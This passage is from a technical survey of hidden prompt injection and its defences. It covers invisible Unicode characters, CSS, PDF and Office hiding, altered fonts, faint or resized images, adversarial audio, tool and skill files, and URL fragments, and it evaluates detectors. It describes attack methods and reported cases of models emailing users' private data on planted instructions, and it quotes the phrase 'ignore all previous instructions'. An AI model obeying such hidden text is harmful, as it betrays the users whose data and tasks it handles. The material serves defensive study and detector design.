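Filter designers can borrow a test for the non-joiner from the domain-name standard, reproduced in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012). The character may stay if it follows a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel in Indic scripts, or if it stands between two letters that would otherwise connect. *CONTEXTJ Rules*, an earlier draft, explains that the first case controls how Indic consonant clusters look and the second is necessary for Persian spelling. A hidden message needs long runs of non-joiners, which fail the test. Emojis need a separate rule for the joiner. *ContextJ (RFC 5892) is Security Theater*, a comment in a debate about web addresses, counts 1,350 emoji sequences that use it, about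 a third of the recommended set, so the filter should also check Unicode's emoji list.

### What a blunt filter breaks

Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant to exchange a mug with the Scottish flag for one with the Welsh flag, using emojis instead of the countries' names. Each emoji consists of seven code points, and a filter that deletes the whole Unicode tag block removes six of them. This leaves two identical black flags, so the model can't tell which mug the customer wants. In *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, AWS publishes code for such a filter and accepts the loss because it affects few flags and few business uses.

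Cisco's sample detection rule would raise a false alarm on the same message, because it triggers on more than ten tag characters and the two flags contain twelve. Rehberger's scanner rates a finding as high only if there are more than ten tag characters in a row or more than 100 in the whole file. It would rate neither flag as high, but an attacker could stay under both limits by splitting a short instruction into pieces. The allowlist in the table needs no such limit, because one tag character outside the three flags is enough to raise an alert.

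Deleting zero-width characters can change the meaning of Persian text. The words for "a letter" (correspondence, *nāme'i*) and "names of" (*nāmhā-ye*) have the same six letters in the same order, but the first also has a non-joiner after the fourth letter. A filter that deletes all zero-width characters would therefore turn a sentence about a letter into one about names before it reaches the model. The domain-name test would keep the non-joiner, because the letters on either side would otherwise connect. The Unicode Consortium warns software developers against such "blind filtering" of joiners and non-joiners.

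### Order, repetition and logging

The filter has to run on the text the model will receive, after the application has extracted and decoded it. For example, HTML can represent an invisible character as a numeric code, so the character itself is present only after decoding. Checking a cleaned copy does not help if the application sends the original to the model. The filter should cover tool results, skill files and tool descriptions as well as the user's message.

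A filter that deletes tag characters may need more than one pass. Java stores each code point above U+FFFF as a pair of shorter codes called surrogates. AWS found that if stray surrogates surround a tag character, deleting it can bring them together to form a new tag character. Its fix deletes stray surrogates and repeats the filter until the text stops changing. However, the code shortens each code point to 16 bits before testing for surrogates, so it also deletes some rare Chinese characters. Replacing a forbidden character with a visible marker would keep the stray surrogates apart. Repeating the filter is still useful, because removing one character can change whether its neighbour passes a context test.

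Cleaning can also rejoin words that an attacker split with zero-width characters. Any detector that looks for suspicious wording should therefore run after cleaning, so that it checks the same text the model receives.

The log needs a copy of the text from before the filter changed it. As trackr.live's *Invisible Unicode Tags Smuggle Instructions Past Your LLM Filter* points out, a gateway that normalises a request before storing it can destroy the evidence. Each entry should record:

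- the document or message the text came from
- the code points found, with their positions and the longest run
- any tag text decoded into readable letters
- the action taken and the filter's version

The log should record code points as numbers, such as U+E0061, because an investigator's screen would not display the characters. The decoded text may still work as an injection, so a company that uses a language model to summarise its security logs should keep that text out of the model's input.

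## Text hidden by the layout of web pages and PDFs

A filter for invisible characters does not catch an instruction written in ordinary letters but hidden by the layout. A web page consists of text and style rules, mostly written in CSS, that set the colour, size and position of each passage. A PDF is closer to a list of drawing commands that each place characters from a font at a given point on the page. Browsers and PDF viewers apply these rules and commands before displaying the page, but many text extraction programs skip this step.

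### Six ways to hide ordinary letters

The methods fall into six groups by what they exploit, and all six exist in both web pages and PDFs. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) tested ten programs that can both display a PDF and extract its text, including Adobe Acrobat and the PDF engines of Chrome and Firefox. The right-hand column gives the number of programs that extracted words they did not display.

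| What the method exploits | Typical forms | Programs that extracted the unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Text that matches its background or is fully transparent | White on white: 9 of 10; transparent: 10 of 10 |
| Size | Letters too small to read or squashed flat | Tiny: 10 of 10; no height: 9 of 10 |
| Position | Text beyond the page edge or outside the area where drawing shows | Below the page: 3 of 10; outside the drawing area: 8 of 10 |
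| Covering objects | An image or filled shape on top of the text | 9 of 10 |
| Visibility settings | Text marked as not to be drawn, or on a layer that is switched off | Not drawn: 9 of 10; layer off: 6 of 10 |
| Altered fonts | Letter shapes that do not match the stored characters | 7 of 10 |

Text beyond the page edge is the only kind that most of the programs dropped.

Attackers can combine these methods. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a scam page for "military glasses" with 24 separate injection attempts. The attacker hid the text using colour, size, position and visibility settings, and labelled the methods in the page's code. The hidden text was an instruction for any AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. A filter that blocks most of the methods would still let some copies of the instruction through. The page's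 scripts assembled some of the text after the page had loaded, in places after a delay, so a check of the original code would have missed it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad-checking system in use.

### What extractors keep and drop

*Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes a small test in which Saxton published a fake council notice about bin collections on a web page in September 2026. The notice gave the price as £52 a year and included six instructions for any AI assistant that read it.

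| Where the instruction was | Could a person see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| In an HTML comment | No | No |
| In a block with its display switched off | No | Yes |
| In white text on white | No | Yes |
| In an image's description | No | No |
| In an element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| In a note on the page addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The extractors that Saxton tried collected all running text in the HTML without applying the CSS. Comments and image descriptions are stored differently, so these extractors left them out, though others keep them. The visible note and three of the five hidden instructions therefore reached the model as ordinary page text.

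The model followed none of the four instructions. Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, through a scheduled job and through a research agent that could run commands and send email. Each time, the answer gave the correct price and listed the four instructions as untrusted text. Saxton then checked for new files, tasks and emails and found none. The test covered only one page and one system, and several of the instructions were blatant, such as a request to email configuration files to an outside address. Saxton uses a separate program to block any session from writing, sending or running anything after it has read a web page, rather than relying on the model to refuse.

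PDF extractors vary more. Besides the ten programs in the table, Liu and Ming tested six tools that prepare documents for language models. Two common Python libraries, PyPDF and PDFMiner, returned the hidden text for every method tested. OpenDataLoader, which advertises a filter for hidden text, removed tiny text, flattened text and switched-off layers, but kept text that was white, transparent, covered or off the page.

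In March 2026 Liu and Ming also tested seven commercial services with one-page documents that used 25 ways to make extracted text differ from displayed text. Depending on the service, between 12 and 21 of the 25 led to an answer based on text that no reader could see. When Liu and Ming removed the trick from each document but kept the visible page the same, none of 1,260 runs produced such an answer. The hidden text made false claims but contained no instructions, so the test measures whether hidden text affects answers and provides little evidence about whether the services would follow hidden instructions.

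The model mattered less than the software in front of it. Three Anthropic models of different sizes all had the same 15 weaknesses. GPT-5.4 had 21 weaknesses through OpenAI's interface and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. A company that has tested its assistant on hidden text should therefore test it again when it changes hosting provider, even if it keeps the same model.

Partial filters can also fail on small pieces of text. The service running Kimi K2.6 mostly removed hidden paragraphs, but it often kept a few hidden characters attached to the end of a visible line. In one test document, these characters added to a visible review code and made it longer.

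### Altered fonts

A font file contains a table that maps each stored character to the shape shown on screen. In an altered font, some of these mappings are wrong, so a stored "3" might look like an "a". With enough changes, the stored characters behind a harmless-looking line can spell out an instruction, which a text extractor will copy.

Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats*, used such fonts to plant instructions in documents for Claude 3, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Instructions to promote a company's slogan succeeded in up to 70% of tests with PDFs and 47% with web pages. Instructions to push a political view succeeded in up to 63% of tests with PDFs and 20% with web pages. A single copy of an instruction worked 10% of the time, and repeating it raised the rate to as much as 50%.

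These rates mostly measure how readily older models followed planted text. The font changes only what people see, and after extraction the model receives the same plain characters it would if the text had been white. The rates for current models could therefore be much lower, even if their extractors are no better.

Xiong and colleagues also connected Claude 3.7 Sonnet to a Gmail account and planted requests to email the user's private data to an attacker. When the request was direct, the model sent names in 50% of tests and ages in 67%, but never Social Security or credit card numbers. When the request posed as a backup for the user, the model sent Social Security numbers in 20% of tests and credit card numbers in 30%. Xiong and colleagues call the wording decisive, but their regression analysis shows a clear effect only for the sensitivity of the data (p = 0.0001), not for the wording (p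 = 0.755). The benefit of disguising the request is therefore less certain than the raw rates suggest.

None of 60 antivirus programs flagged the altered fonts. Such programs look mainly for harmful code, and these fonts contain none.

PDFs allow a second version of the trick. A PDF can include a separate table that determines which characters software returns when someone searches or copies text. The table has a legitimate use, because many PDF fonts number their letters in their own way, but the PDF standard does not require it to match the shapes on the page. Liu and Ming give the example of a character code that is displayed as "R" but extracted as "A". All six document-preparation tools in their study extracted the false text. A filter that deletes hidden text would not help, because all the text is visible and only its extracted form is wrong.

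Fonts can also hide text from the model. Malwarebytes' *Researchers found font-rendering trick to hide malicious commands* (2026) describes a demonstration page containing text that people could read but that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and other assistants did not detect. Malwarebytes compares the trick to scams that persuade people to infect their own computers. Someone might ask an assistant whether the steps on a page are safe and get a reassuring answer based on different text. The model follows no planted instruction, so this is not prompt injection, but a check that looks only for extra text in the model view would miss it.

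### Word, Excel and PowerPoint files

Some ordinary features of Office files hide text from readers. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, put marked text in different parts of these files and ran ten common extractors on them. In 19 places, at least one extractor returned text that people don't see in the normal view, such as hidden rows, speaker notes and text beyond the edge of a slide. In 12 other places, at least one extractor dropped text that people do see, such as footers and footnotes.

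Li then counted how often these features occur in 2,229 files from government and open-data collections. Hidden text appeared in 7% of the Word documents, and 71% of the presentations had speaker notes. A detector that flagged everything a human reader doesn't normally see would therefore flag most presentations, nearly all of them harmless.

Some of Li's attacks contained no hidden text. A spreadsheet cell can store 1,000,000 but display $1,000, because accountants often show figures in thousands. Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors returned the stored number. In October 2026 this trick misled seven of eight assistants and coding agents in at least nine of ten trials. In a separate test on extracted text, Claude Opus 5.5 checked the inflated total against the individual items and found that it matched, because the extractor had inflated the items too.

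### Comparing the page with its extracted text

Murray built a detector, PhantomLint, that looks for text which is both suspicious and hidden. It works in five steps:

1. Divide the document into small blocks of text.
2. Compare the passages in each block with a list of ten typical phrases, using embeddings so that similar wording also matches.
3. For each suspicious block, find the smallest rectangle on the page that contains it and render that rectangle as an image.
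4. Run OCR on the image.
5. List the words that are in the block but not in the OCR result. If they overlap with the suspicious passage, report a hidden instruction.

Suppose a paper contains the sentence "recommend accepting this paper" in white. The second step flags the sentence. Its rectangle is blank, so OCR returns nothing and all four words count as hidden. If an article on prompt injection prints the same sentence in black, OCR reads it and the tool does not report it.

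The rectangle has to be small so that a visible copy of the same words elsewhere on the page doesn't mask the hidden one. Limiting OCR to suspicious blocks also saves time. The OCR program Murray used could read almost-white letters on a white background, which people cannot, so PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

The published pseudocode returns a result at the first suspicious block, even if that block turns out to be visible, so a hidden instruction later in the document would go unchecked. Murray describes the tool as examining every block, and a working version should do so.

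The comparison also ignores word order, so the list of missing words will be empty if a file stores the words of a visible sentence in a different order. Li built a slide that displayed "Contractor indemnifies Client", but several extractors returned the sentence with the two parties swapped. PhantomLint would find no missing words, and it would probably not have examined the slide anyway, because nothing in it resembles an injection.

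### How good is PhantomLint?

Murray first made 26 files (16 PDFs and 10 web pages) that hid instructions using nine methods, and PhantomLint found the instruction in every file. The altered font in this test drew every character as a blank, which is the easiest case for OCR. A font that drew different, readable words should also produce a mismatch, but Murray did not test one.

The next test used 119 real documents, 113 with a hidden instruction and six with a visible one. PhantomLint flagged all 113 and none of the six. If the 113 were a random sample of hidden instructions, a miss rate above about 3% would be unlikely.

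The documents were far from a random sample. Seventeen came from an earlier report on hidden prompts in preprints. Murray found the others by searching Google for phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is on the detector's list word for word, and "recommend hiring this candidate", which is close to another entry. The search therefore favoured documents that would pass the detector's second step. Some of the hidden prompts were also identical to the default output of a public tool, so there were fewer than 113 independent attacks. The result is good evidence that PhantomLint can tell hidden text from visible text once it has flagged the wording as suspicious, but it provides little evidence about recall for instructions that are worded differently.

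To measure false alarms, Murray ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-positive rate of about 0.092%. In two of them, OCR misread non-English letters, and the third had a long passage in very small type. Scanned files or documents in other scripts could easily produce more false alarms.

Murray chose these papers because ICML's organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, but PhantomLint found none. The authors may have removed the prompts before the final versions went online, the papers with hidden prompts may have been among the three that were withdrawn, or PhantomLint may have missed the prompts. Only the last would be a failure of the tool, and nobody can tell which explanation is right without searching the papers manually.

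The average check took 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole set. A conference could accept that delay, but it is too long for someone waiting for an assistant to summarise an attachment.

### Learning from the structure of the PDF

*CrackedPDFs*, the July 2026 study by Thienpreecha and Subramanian, instead trains a detector to recognise injected files. The benchmark contains 29,322 PDFs made from 4,983 synthetic one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and course handouts. Of these PDFs, 9,774 contain a hidden instruction, and each has a matched control, a harmless variant of the same document without the instruction. The controls make it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising traces of the program that made the files. All versions of a document stay together in either the training set or the test set.

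The main detector is a hybrid. It uses features of the PDF's structure, such as counts of white, tiny or off-page text, together with the extracted words. On 2,919 test files it produced these results:

| | Contains an injection | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 971 | 78 |
| Let through | 2 | 1,868 |

Recall is 99.8% and precision is 92.6%, which gives an F1 score (their harmonic mean) of 0.960. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, received only the extracted text and had a recall of 25.2%, so it missed about three in four injections.

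Thienpreecha and Subramanian conclude that a detector should inspect a PDF before extraction discards its structure. This is sensible, but their results support it less strongly than the gap between the two scores suggests. Two models that used only structure did poorly, with F1 scores of 0.502 and 0.651, so the hybrid needs the words as well. A simple word-frequency model that used only text scored perfectly, but it had partly learned to recognise markers that the benchmark's software had left around the planted instructions. The hybrid's text did not contain those markers. A text-only model trained on the same cleaned text would show how much the structure adds, but the published results do not include one. PromptGuard's low recall may be due as much to unfamiliar wording as to the missing layout.

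The detector also performed poorly on acrostics, which were not in its training data. In an acrostic, the first letters of words or lines spell out the message, so no suspicious phrase appears in the text. The detector scored the injected file higher than its matched control 42.4% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The study tested only detectors, so it does not show whether a language model would recognize such a message or follow it.

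### How many alerts would be real

One-third of the CrackedPDFs test files contained an injection, which is far more than most organisations would receive. If *p* is the share of injected files, then:

precision = (recall × *p*) / (recall × *p* + false-positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Suppose 100 of 100,000 files contain injections. The hybrid detector would catch nearly all of them, but it would also flag 4.0% of the 99,900 harmless files, or about 4,004. Its precision would fall from 92.6% to about 2.4%, and a reviewer would open roughly 41 flagged files for each real injection. At PhantomLint's false-positive rate, there would be about 92 false alarms, and precision would be about 52% if it caught every injection.

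| Share of files injected | Precision, hybrid detector | Precision, PhantomLint with perfect recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20% | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.4% | 52% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.25% | 10% |

Both false-positive rates in the table are less certain than they appear. PhantomLint's is based on only three errors, and its 95% confidence interval is about 0.02% to 0.27%. If one file in 1,000 contains an injection, that interval implies a precision between 27% and 84%, assuming PhantomLint detects every injection.

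The hybrid's measured false-alarm rate may be too high for ordinary files. Its accuracy on the 973 injected files and their 973 matched controls was 95.9%, or 80 errors. Two were the missed injections, so the other 78 must have been false alarms. The whole test produced only 78 false alarms, so the detector flagged 8% of the matched controls and none of the other 973 harmless files. An organisation whose documents resemble those other files would see far fewer false alarms. But no errors in 973 files is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.3%, at which only a quarter of the alerts would be real.

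A scanner can also correctly detect hidden text that isn't an attack, such as the instructions ICML hid in papers to catch reviewers using AI. The Transmitter reports that a researcher found a similar prompt in the copy of her paper that NeurIPS, another large conference, had prepared for reviewers. A scanner on a reviewer's computer could flag every such paper. ICML also uses detectors to enforce its ban on injections by authors, and it needs to run them on the files authors uploaded, before the organisers add their own hidden text.

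### Rendering pages without slowing everything down

An application can avoid most of these problems by giving the model an image of each page, or the OCR text from that image, instead of the extracted text. Hidden text then doesn't reach the prompt, though visible injections still do. Liu and Ming call this the strongest defence against such PDFs if the application uses it every time.

None of Liu and Ming's 25 tricks worked on Google's Gemini 3 web chat in documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages, but 21 worked when they put the same attack at the end of a 120-page document. The service had probably switched from page images to extracted text, perhaps to save money, and it gave the user no sign of the change. Testing only short files would miss this, so the test set should include some files of the maximum length the application accepts.

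Liu and Ming also wrote a faster scanner that checks the PDF's code for features that can make the two views differ. It averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, compared with more than 20 seconds for rendering and OCR. The scanner recognised all 25 tricks, but Liu and Ming had written a rule for each one, so this result doesn't estimate recall against new attacks. It gave its strongest hidden-text warnings for 0.28% of 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web. Its font rules flagged 6.8% of academic papers, because common typesetting software leaves out the table that links shapes to characters. Liu and Ming inspected 30 of the flagged papers and found no attacks.

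The slower OCR check could run only on files the scanner flags. This would avoid most of the delay, but any attack the scanner misses would never reach OCR. For a contract or a payment request, rendering every page for OCR is worth the extra time.

For Office files, Li's defence, Prism, uses the rules of the file format to work out which text a person would see, and can pass only that text to the model. This takes about half a millisecond per Word or Excel file, but slides and floating text boxes need real rendering, which takes about 12 seconds. When used only to raise alerts, Prism flagged 5 of 193 harmless files (2.6%), which would again give a reviewer too many false alarms if injections were rare. Passing only the visible text to the model avoids these alerts, but still depends on correctly identifying what people can see. In one of Li's tests, text half a point high got past the fast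 check.

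## Images, audio, metadata and structured data

Giving a model an image of each page keeps hidden PDF text out of the prompt, but images can also carry instructions, as can recordings, tool descriptions and web addresses. A scanner that searches document text has little text to search in an image or a recording, and it may never receive a tool's description or a complete web address.

### Faint lettering in screenshots

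An AI browser has a built-in assistant that can read pages and act on them. In October 2025 Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, described an attack on Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*. They wrote instructions in pale blue on yellow, which a person would hardly notice. When a user took a screenshot and asked about it, Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. The post demonstrates the attack but gives no success rate.

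How well faint text works depends heavily on the model. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) added one line of text to the top of document images to try to make the model call a tool that the user had not asked for. They had refined the wording through repeated trials.

| Model | Compliance, high contrast and large type | Compliance, nearly the same colour as the page | Compliance, 8-pixel type |
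|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 0% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 77% | 76% |

The attack worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 only when the line was easy for a user to see, but hiding the line made the attack only slightly less effective on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who refined the wording specifically for faint text might do better on all three models.

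Showing the user the same screenshot would not help here, because the words are just as faint in it. The application can instead run OCR on the exact image the model receives and search the extracted text for instructions. This OCR stands in for the model, so it should detect as much faint text as possible, unlike the OCR in PhantomLint, which should miss what a person would miss.

Chen, Tsai and colleagues also tried several defences on the images that had worked best against each undefended model:

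| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Telling the model to call only tools the user requested | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging the image again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding OCR text with detected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| Adding all the OCR text, between two warnings not to obey it | 21% | 6% | 5% |

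In the OCR tests, the model received the original image as well as the extracted text. Removing injections from the text probably helped so little because the words were still in the picture. An application that needs only the wording of a receipt or form could send the filtered text alone, but the model would then not see photographs, charts or layout. The attackers did not adapt to any of these defences, so a determined attacker would probably succeed more often than the table shows.

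A detector can also inspect the screenshot directly. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a specialised detector reached an F1 score of 0.933 on full-page screenshots, with a false-positive rate of 6.1%. General models did much worse. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score fell from 0.784 on page text to 0.375 on screenshots, so a model's score on text is a poor guide to its score on images. Even the specialised detector would raise about three false alarms in a harmless task that involved 50 screenshots.

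### Text that appears after resizing

Many applications shrink large images before sending them to a model. The software calculates each pixel of the small version from a few pixels of the original, giving some more weight than others. In the simplest method, shrinking an image to a quarter of its width and height keeps one pixel in 16 and ignores the rest. An image can therefore look harmless at full size but contain readable text after shrinking.

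Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes successful attacks of this kind on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and several other products. In Google's command-line tool for Gemini, an image made the model email the user's calendar data to the attacker. The setup approved every tool call without asking the user. Google's Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image, although the model received the smaller one.

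In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how the effect depends on image size. They made 300 images, each 512 pixels square, that blended an instruction into a textured scene such as foliage, and asked four models what text each image contained. A trial counted as a success if the model missed the instruction at full size but found it when the image was shrunk. The average success rate was 59% at 64 pixels, 18% at 128 and about 6% at 336. Few applications are likely to shrink an image to 64 pixels, and Zhao and colleagues call that size a stress test.

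A model that reads an instruction also does not necessarily obey it. When two web agents viewed pages containing these images, the rate of harmful actions rose only from about 2% to about 4%. These low figures do not rule out the attacks that Trail of Bits demonstrated, because it fitted each image to the resizing software of a particular product, while Zhao and colleagues used the same images for every model.

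The simplest protection is to set a maximum upload size and never shrink images, which means rejecting some large photographs and scans. If an application has to resize images, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the image that the model will receive. A preview is of little use when an agent works unattended, so the application should also run OCR on the resized image.

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, ScaleGuard, for cases where the final image size is unknown. It reads each image at full size and in nine smaller versions, and rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not at full size. ScaleGuard stopped 26 of the 43 attack images that worked without it. After the attacker adapted for one round, it stopped 11 of 17. It rejected none of 110 harmless images, but the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%. Reading each image ten times could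 cause a noticeable delay, which Zhao and colleagues did not measure. A developer who controls the resizing needs to read only the final image, provided the model's supplier does not resize it again.

### Pixel changes without lettering

Some malicious images contain no text. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate small pixel changes that push the model towards a chosen output. OCR finds nothing in such an image, and the image looks ordinary in a preview.

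Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *AVERT*, tested attacks of this kind on four fairly small open models, where they succeeded 86–90% of the time on average. Their defence, also called AVERT, works in four steps:

1. Let the model answer the user's question as usual.
2. Compare the model's internal activity with its activity on ordinary images, and find the directions in which it is most unusual.
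3. Calculate how likely the same answer would be without that unusual activity, and how likely it would be if the user had asked something unrelated, such as the capital of France.
4. If the answer depends on the unusual activity or would be just as likely for any question, generate a new answer with that activity removed.

AVERT cut the average attack success rate to 0.6% or less, and the models kept at least 96% of their normal performance on ordinary tasks. Attackers who knew how AVERT worked still succeeded in 23–26% of trials against one of the models, even when they could change each colour value in the image by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255.

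Cleaning every image reduces normal performance much more than AVERT does. Nguyen and colleagues compared AVERT with a method that redraws each image using a separate image-generating model. Redrawing stopped all the attacks, but three of the four models kept only about 68% of their normal performance. The losses were largest on documents, charts and web pages because redrawing erases fine text.

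AVERT needs access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model over the internet doesn't normally have. Attackers have a similar difficulty. Chen, Tsai and colleagues tried two published attacks that calculate pixel changes on one model and use them against another, and neither worked on any of the commercial or open models they tested. But attacks may improve, so developers who use rented models should limit what an image can trigger, for example by requiring the user's confirmation before the assistant sends data or runs a command.

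### Audio

Models that process sound directly can also follow instructions that a listener would not hear. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered recordings with changes that resembled room echo. Across 13 open models, the attack's average success rate was 79–96%, depending on the type of misbehaviour, which ranged from refusing to help to misusing tools. Recordings that had worked on a local model also caused tool misuse in 41–65% of trials on three commercial voice agents.

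The evidence that people wouldn't notice the change is weaker. It comes from calculated measures of sound quality, with no listening test, and the comparison recordings already had echo added. A listener who knew the original might well hear a difference.

Most of the countermeasures that Chen, Wang and colleagues tried did poorly. Warning the model with examples did little against most types of attack. Asking it to check its own answer caught 28% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 4%. A detector that compared the model's attention to the recording with its attention to the user's request had a recall of 93%. Recall fell to 69% when the attacker weakened the manipulation, and the attack remained almost as effective. Like AVERT, this detector needs access to the model's internals.

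An application that needs only the words in a recording can use a separate program to transcribe it and give the model the transcript, which an ordinary text scanner can check. Transcription adds delay and loses tone of voice, music and background sound. The transcription program could also be vulnerable, but the attacker would have to fool a different system.

Attackers can also use ordinary speech. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) tested 11 agents with instructions played while the user was talking. One of them, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, followed the instructions 69% of the time on average. The proposed defence separates the voices and checks whether they are consistent with each other. Its false-positive rate rises when many people are speaking, so it would suit a personal assistant better than a meeting recorder.

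Yet models seem less likely to follow an instruction given as speech than as text. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), converting untrusted text to speech reduced attack success from 27.3% to 1.3% on one model and from 50.5% to 15.8% on another. The attacks used fixed wording and unmanipulated audio, so these results do not contradict the high success rates for manipulated recordings. Speech conversion adds delay and expense and limits text length, which makes it impractical for most documents.

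### Tool descriptions and skill files

An agent chooses between tools by reading their names and descriptions, which the tools' suppliers write and users rarely see. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) warns that an attacker can plant instructions in a description. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) A supplier that hosts a tool can also change its description after the user has approved it. Microsoft recommends scanning prompts and tool interactions, and allowing only approved components.

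The application should also show the full description when it asks for approval, keep a copy, and ask again if the text changes. Users would then have to review harmless updates too, and some would soon approve them without reading them.

Skill files can hide text from people in a different way. Many are written in Markdown, a simple format for marking up text, and a viewer that turns the file into a formatted page leaves out any HTML comments. The agent usually receives the raw file, comments included. *When Skills Lie* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of such comments on two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.5-Air. The user asked only for help formatting code, but a hidden comment made both models propose tools for reading passwords and other secrets. Neither model did so when the file had no hidden comment, or when a system prompt told it to treat skills as untrusted.

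The study reports one outcome per model in each condition, so it gives no compliance rate. It also counted any mention of a sensitive tool as a success, even if nothing ran. Still, the mismatch is easy to fix. Wang and colleagues advise developers to remove hidden content before the model receives it or to make the model's version of the file available for review. Removing comments does little harm to most skills, though a skill that teaches HTML might lose part of its examples.

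Removing comments doesn't make a skill safe. In *Agent Skills Enable a New Class of Realistic and Trivially Simple Prompt Injections*, Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko (2025) placed instructions deep in long skill files and in the scripts those files refer to. A reviewer who read everything could have found them, but few people will read a long file and all its scripts before installing a skill.

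### File metadata and web addresses

Files carry metadata, such as an author's name, a title or the date of a photograph. This metadata becomes a hidden channel if the application adds it to the prompt without showing it to the user. In March, Microsoft (2026) advised companies to choose AI tools that remove hidden metadata, but did not test how well the removal works. A sensible filter would pass on only the fields that the task requires. An assistant that sorts photographs needs the date and perhaps the location, but it usually does not need a free-text comment.

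The same guidance describes an attack through a URL fragment, the part of a web address after the # sign. In Microsoft's example, a finance analyst opens a link to a trusted news site and asks an AI tool for a summary. The tool puts the whole address in the prompt, including a fragment that contains an instruction to make the summary very negative. The page itself is harmless, so scanning its text would not reveal the instruction. Browsers do not send fragments to the website, so the site's security checks cannot detect the instruction either.

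The summarising tool should therefore remove the fragment before it builds the prompt. Some sites use fragments to decide what to display, so the tool may still need the full address to load the page.

Other parts of an address can also contain instructions. Microsoft found that some companies' "Summarize with AI" buttons link to the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Removing fragments would not stop them, because the instruction is in the part of the link that supplies the prompt. The assistant could display the whole prompt and wait for the user to send it, which would add one click.

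### A separate check for each format

Structured data, such as tables of measurements, can also get past a text scanner. In *Hiding in Plain Floats*, Sinha and Chavan (2026) found that text classifiers missed content carried as numbers, while a format check and semantic validation blocked it.

A single scanner at the edge of a company's network would miss many of these channels. It would inspect a photograph before the application shrinks it, and it would receive a web request without the URL fragment. Each format needs a check at the point where it becomes model input. The application should check an image after the last resizing and a tool description every time it loads one. If it turns numbers into a written report, it should validate the numbers first, because the report could already contain the planted content.

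Repeating these checks slows down an agent that takes a new screenshot at every step. *SnapGuard* (2026), a lightweight screenshot detector, ran eight times faster than asking GPT-4o to inspect each image and needed no extra graphics memory. It is fast enough to check every screenshot, leaving slower OCR for steps that could send data or spend money.

Limiting actions takes less computing time, but it makes the assistant less useful. Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping AI browsing separate from ordinary browsing, and letting the assistant open sites or read email only when the user explicitly asks. Someone who wants an agent to handle their accounts while they are away would lose much of the benefit. Each confirmation prompt must also cover only one action. Schmotz and colleagues found that when a user chose "Don't ask again" for a harmless action in a popular coding agent, the approval could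 carry over to closely related harmful ones.

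## How common hidden instructions are, and whether deleting them would be enough

Most of the success rates reported so far come from researchers' own test files. To find out how many instructions people have planted on the web, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, mostly variations on "ignore previous instructions". Two reviewers checked the matches by hand, judging near-identical ones as a group. They rejected more than half of the matches in the archive, many of them tutorials or news articles that quoted an injection.

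Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections on 9,676 archived web pages, or about one page in 124,000. Adding results from Censys and Shodan, two search services for internet-connected machines, brought the total to 15,387. They searched those two services specifically for injections, so only the archive figures indicate how common injections are.

Many of the injections are copies. Khodayari and colleagues grouped similar wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of these accounted for 95% of the injections. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times on 373 hosts (a host is roughly one website). Another, a request for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. The number of people who decided to plant injections is therefore probably closer to the 2,042 hosts than to the 15,387 injections.

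### Where the instructions were and what they asked for

| Location | Injections | Share |
|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers, which a server sends ahead of the page | 7,887 | 51% |
| Ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs | 4,608 | 30% |
| Structured data, mostly facts about the page written for search engines | 1,996 | 13% |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% |
| Page metadata, such as descriptions for link previews | 221 | 1% |

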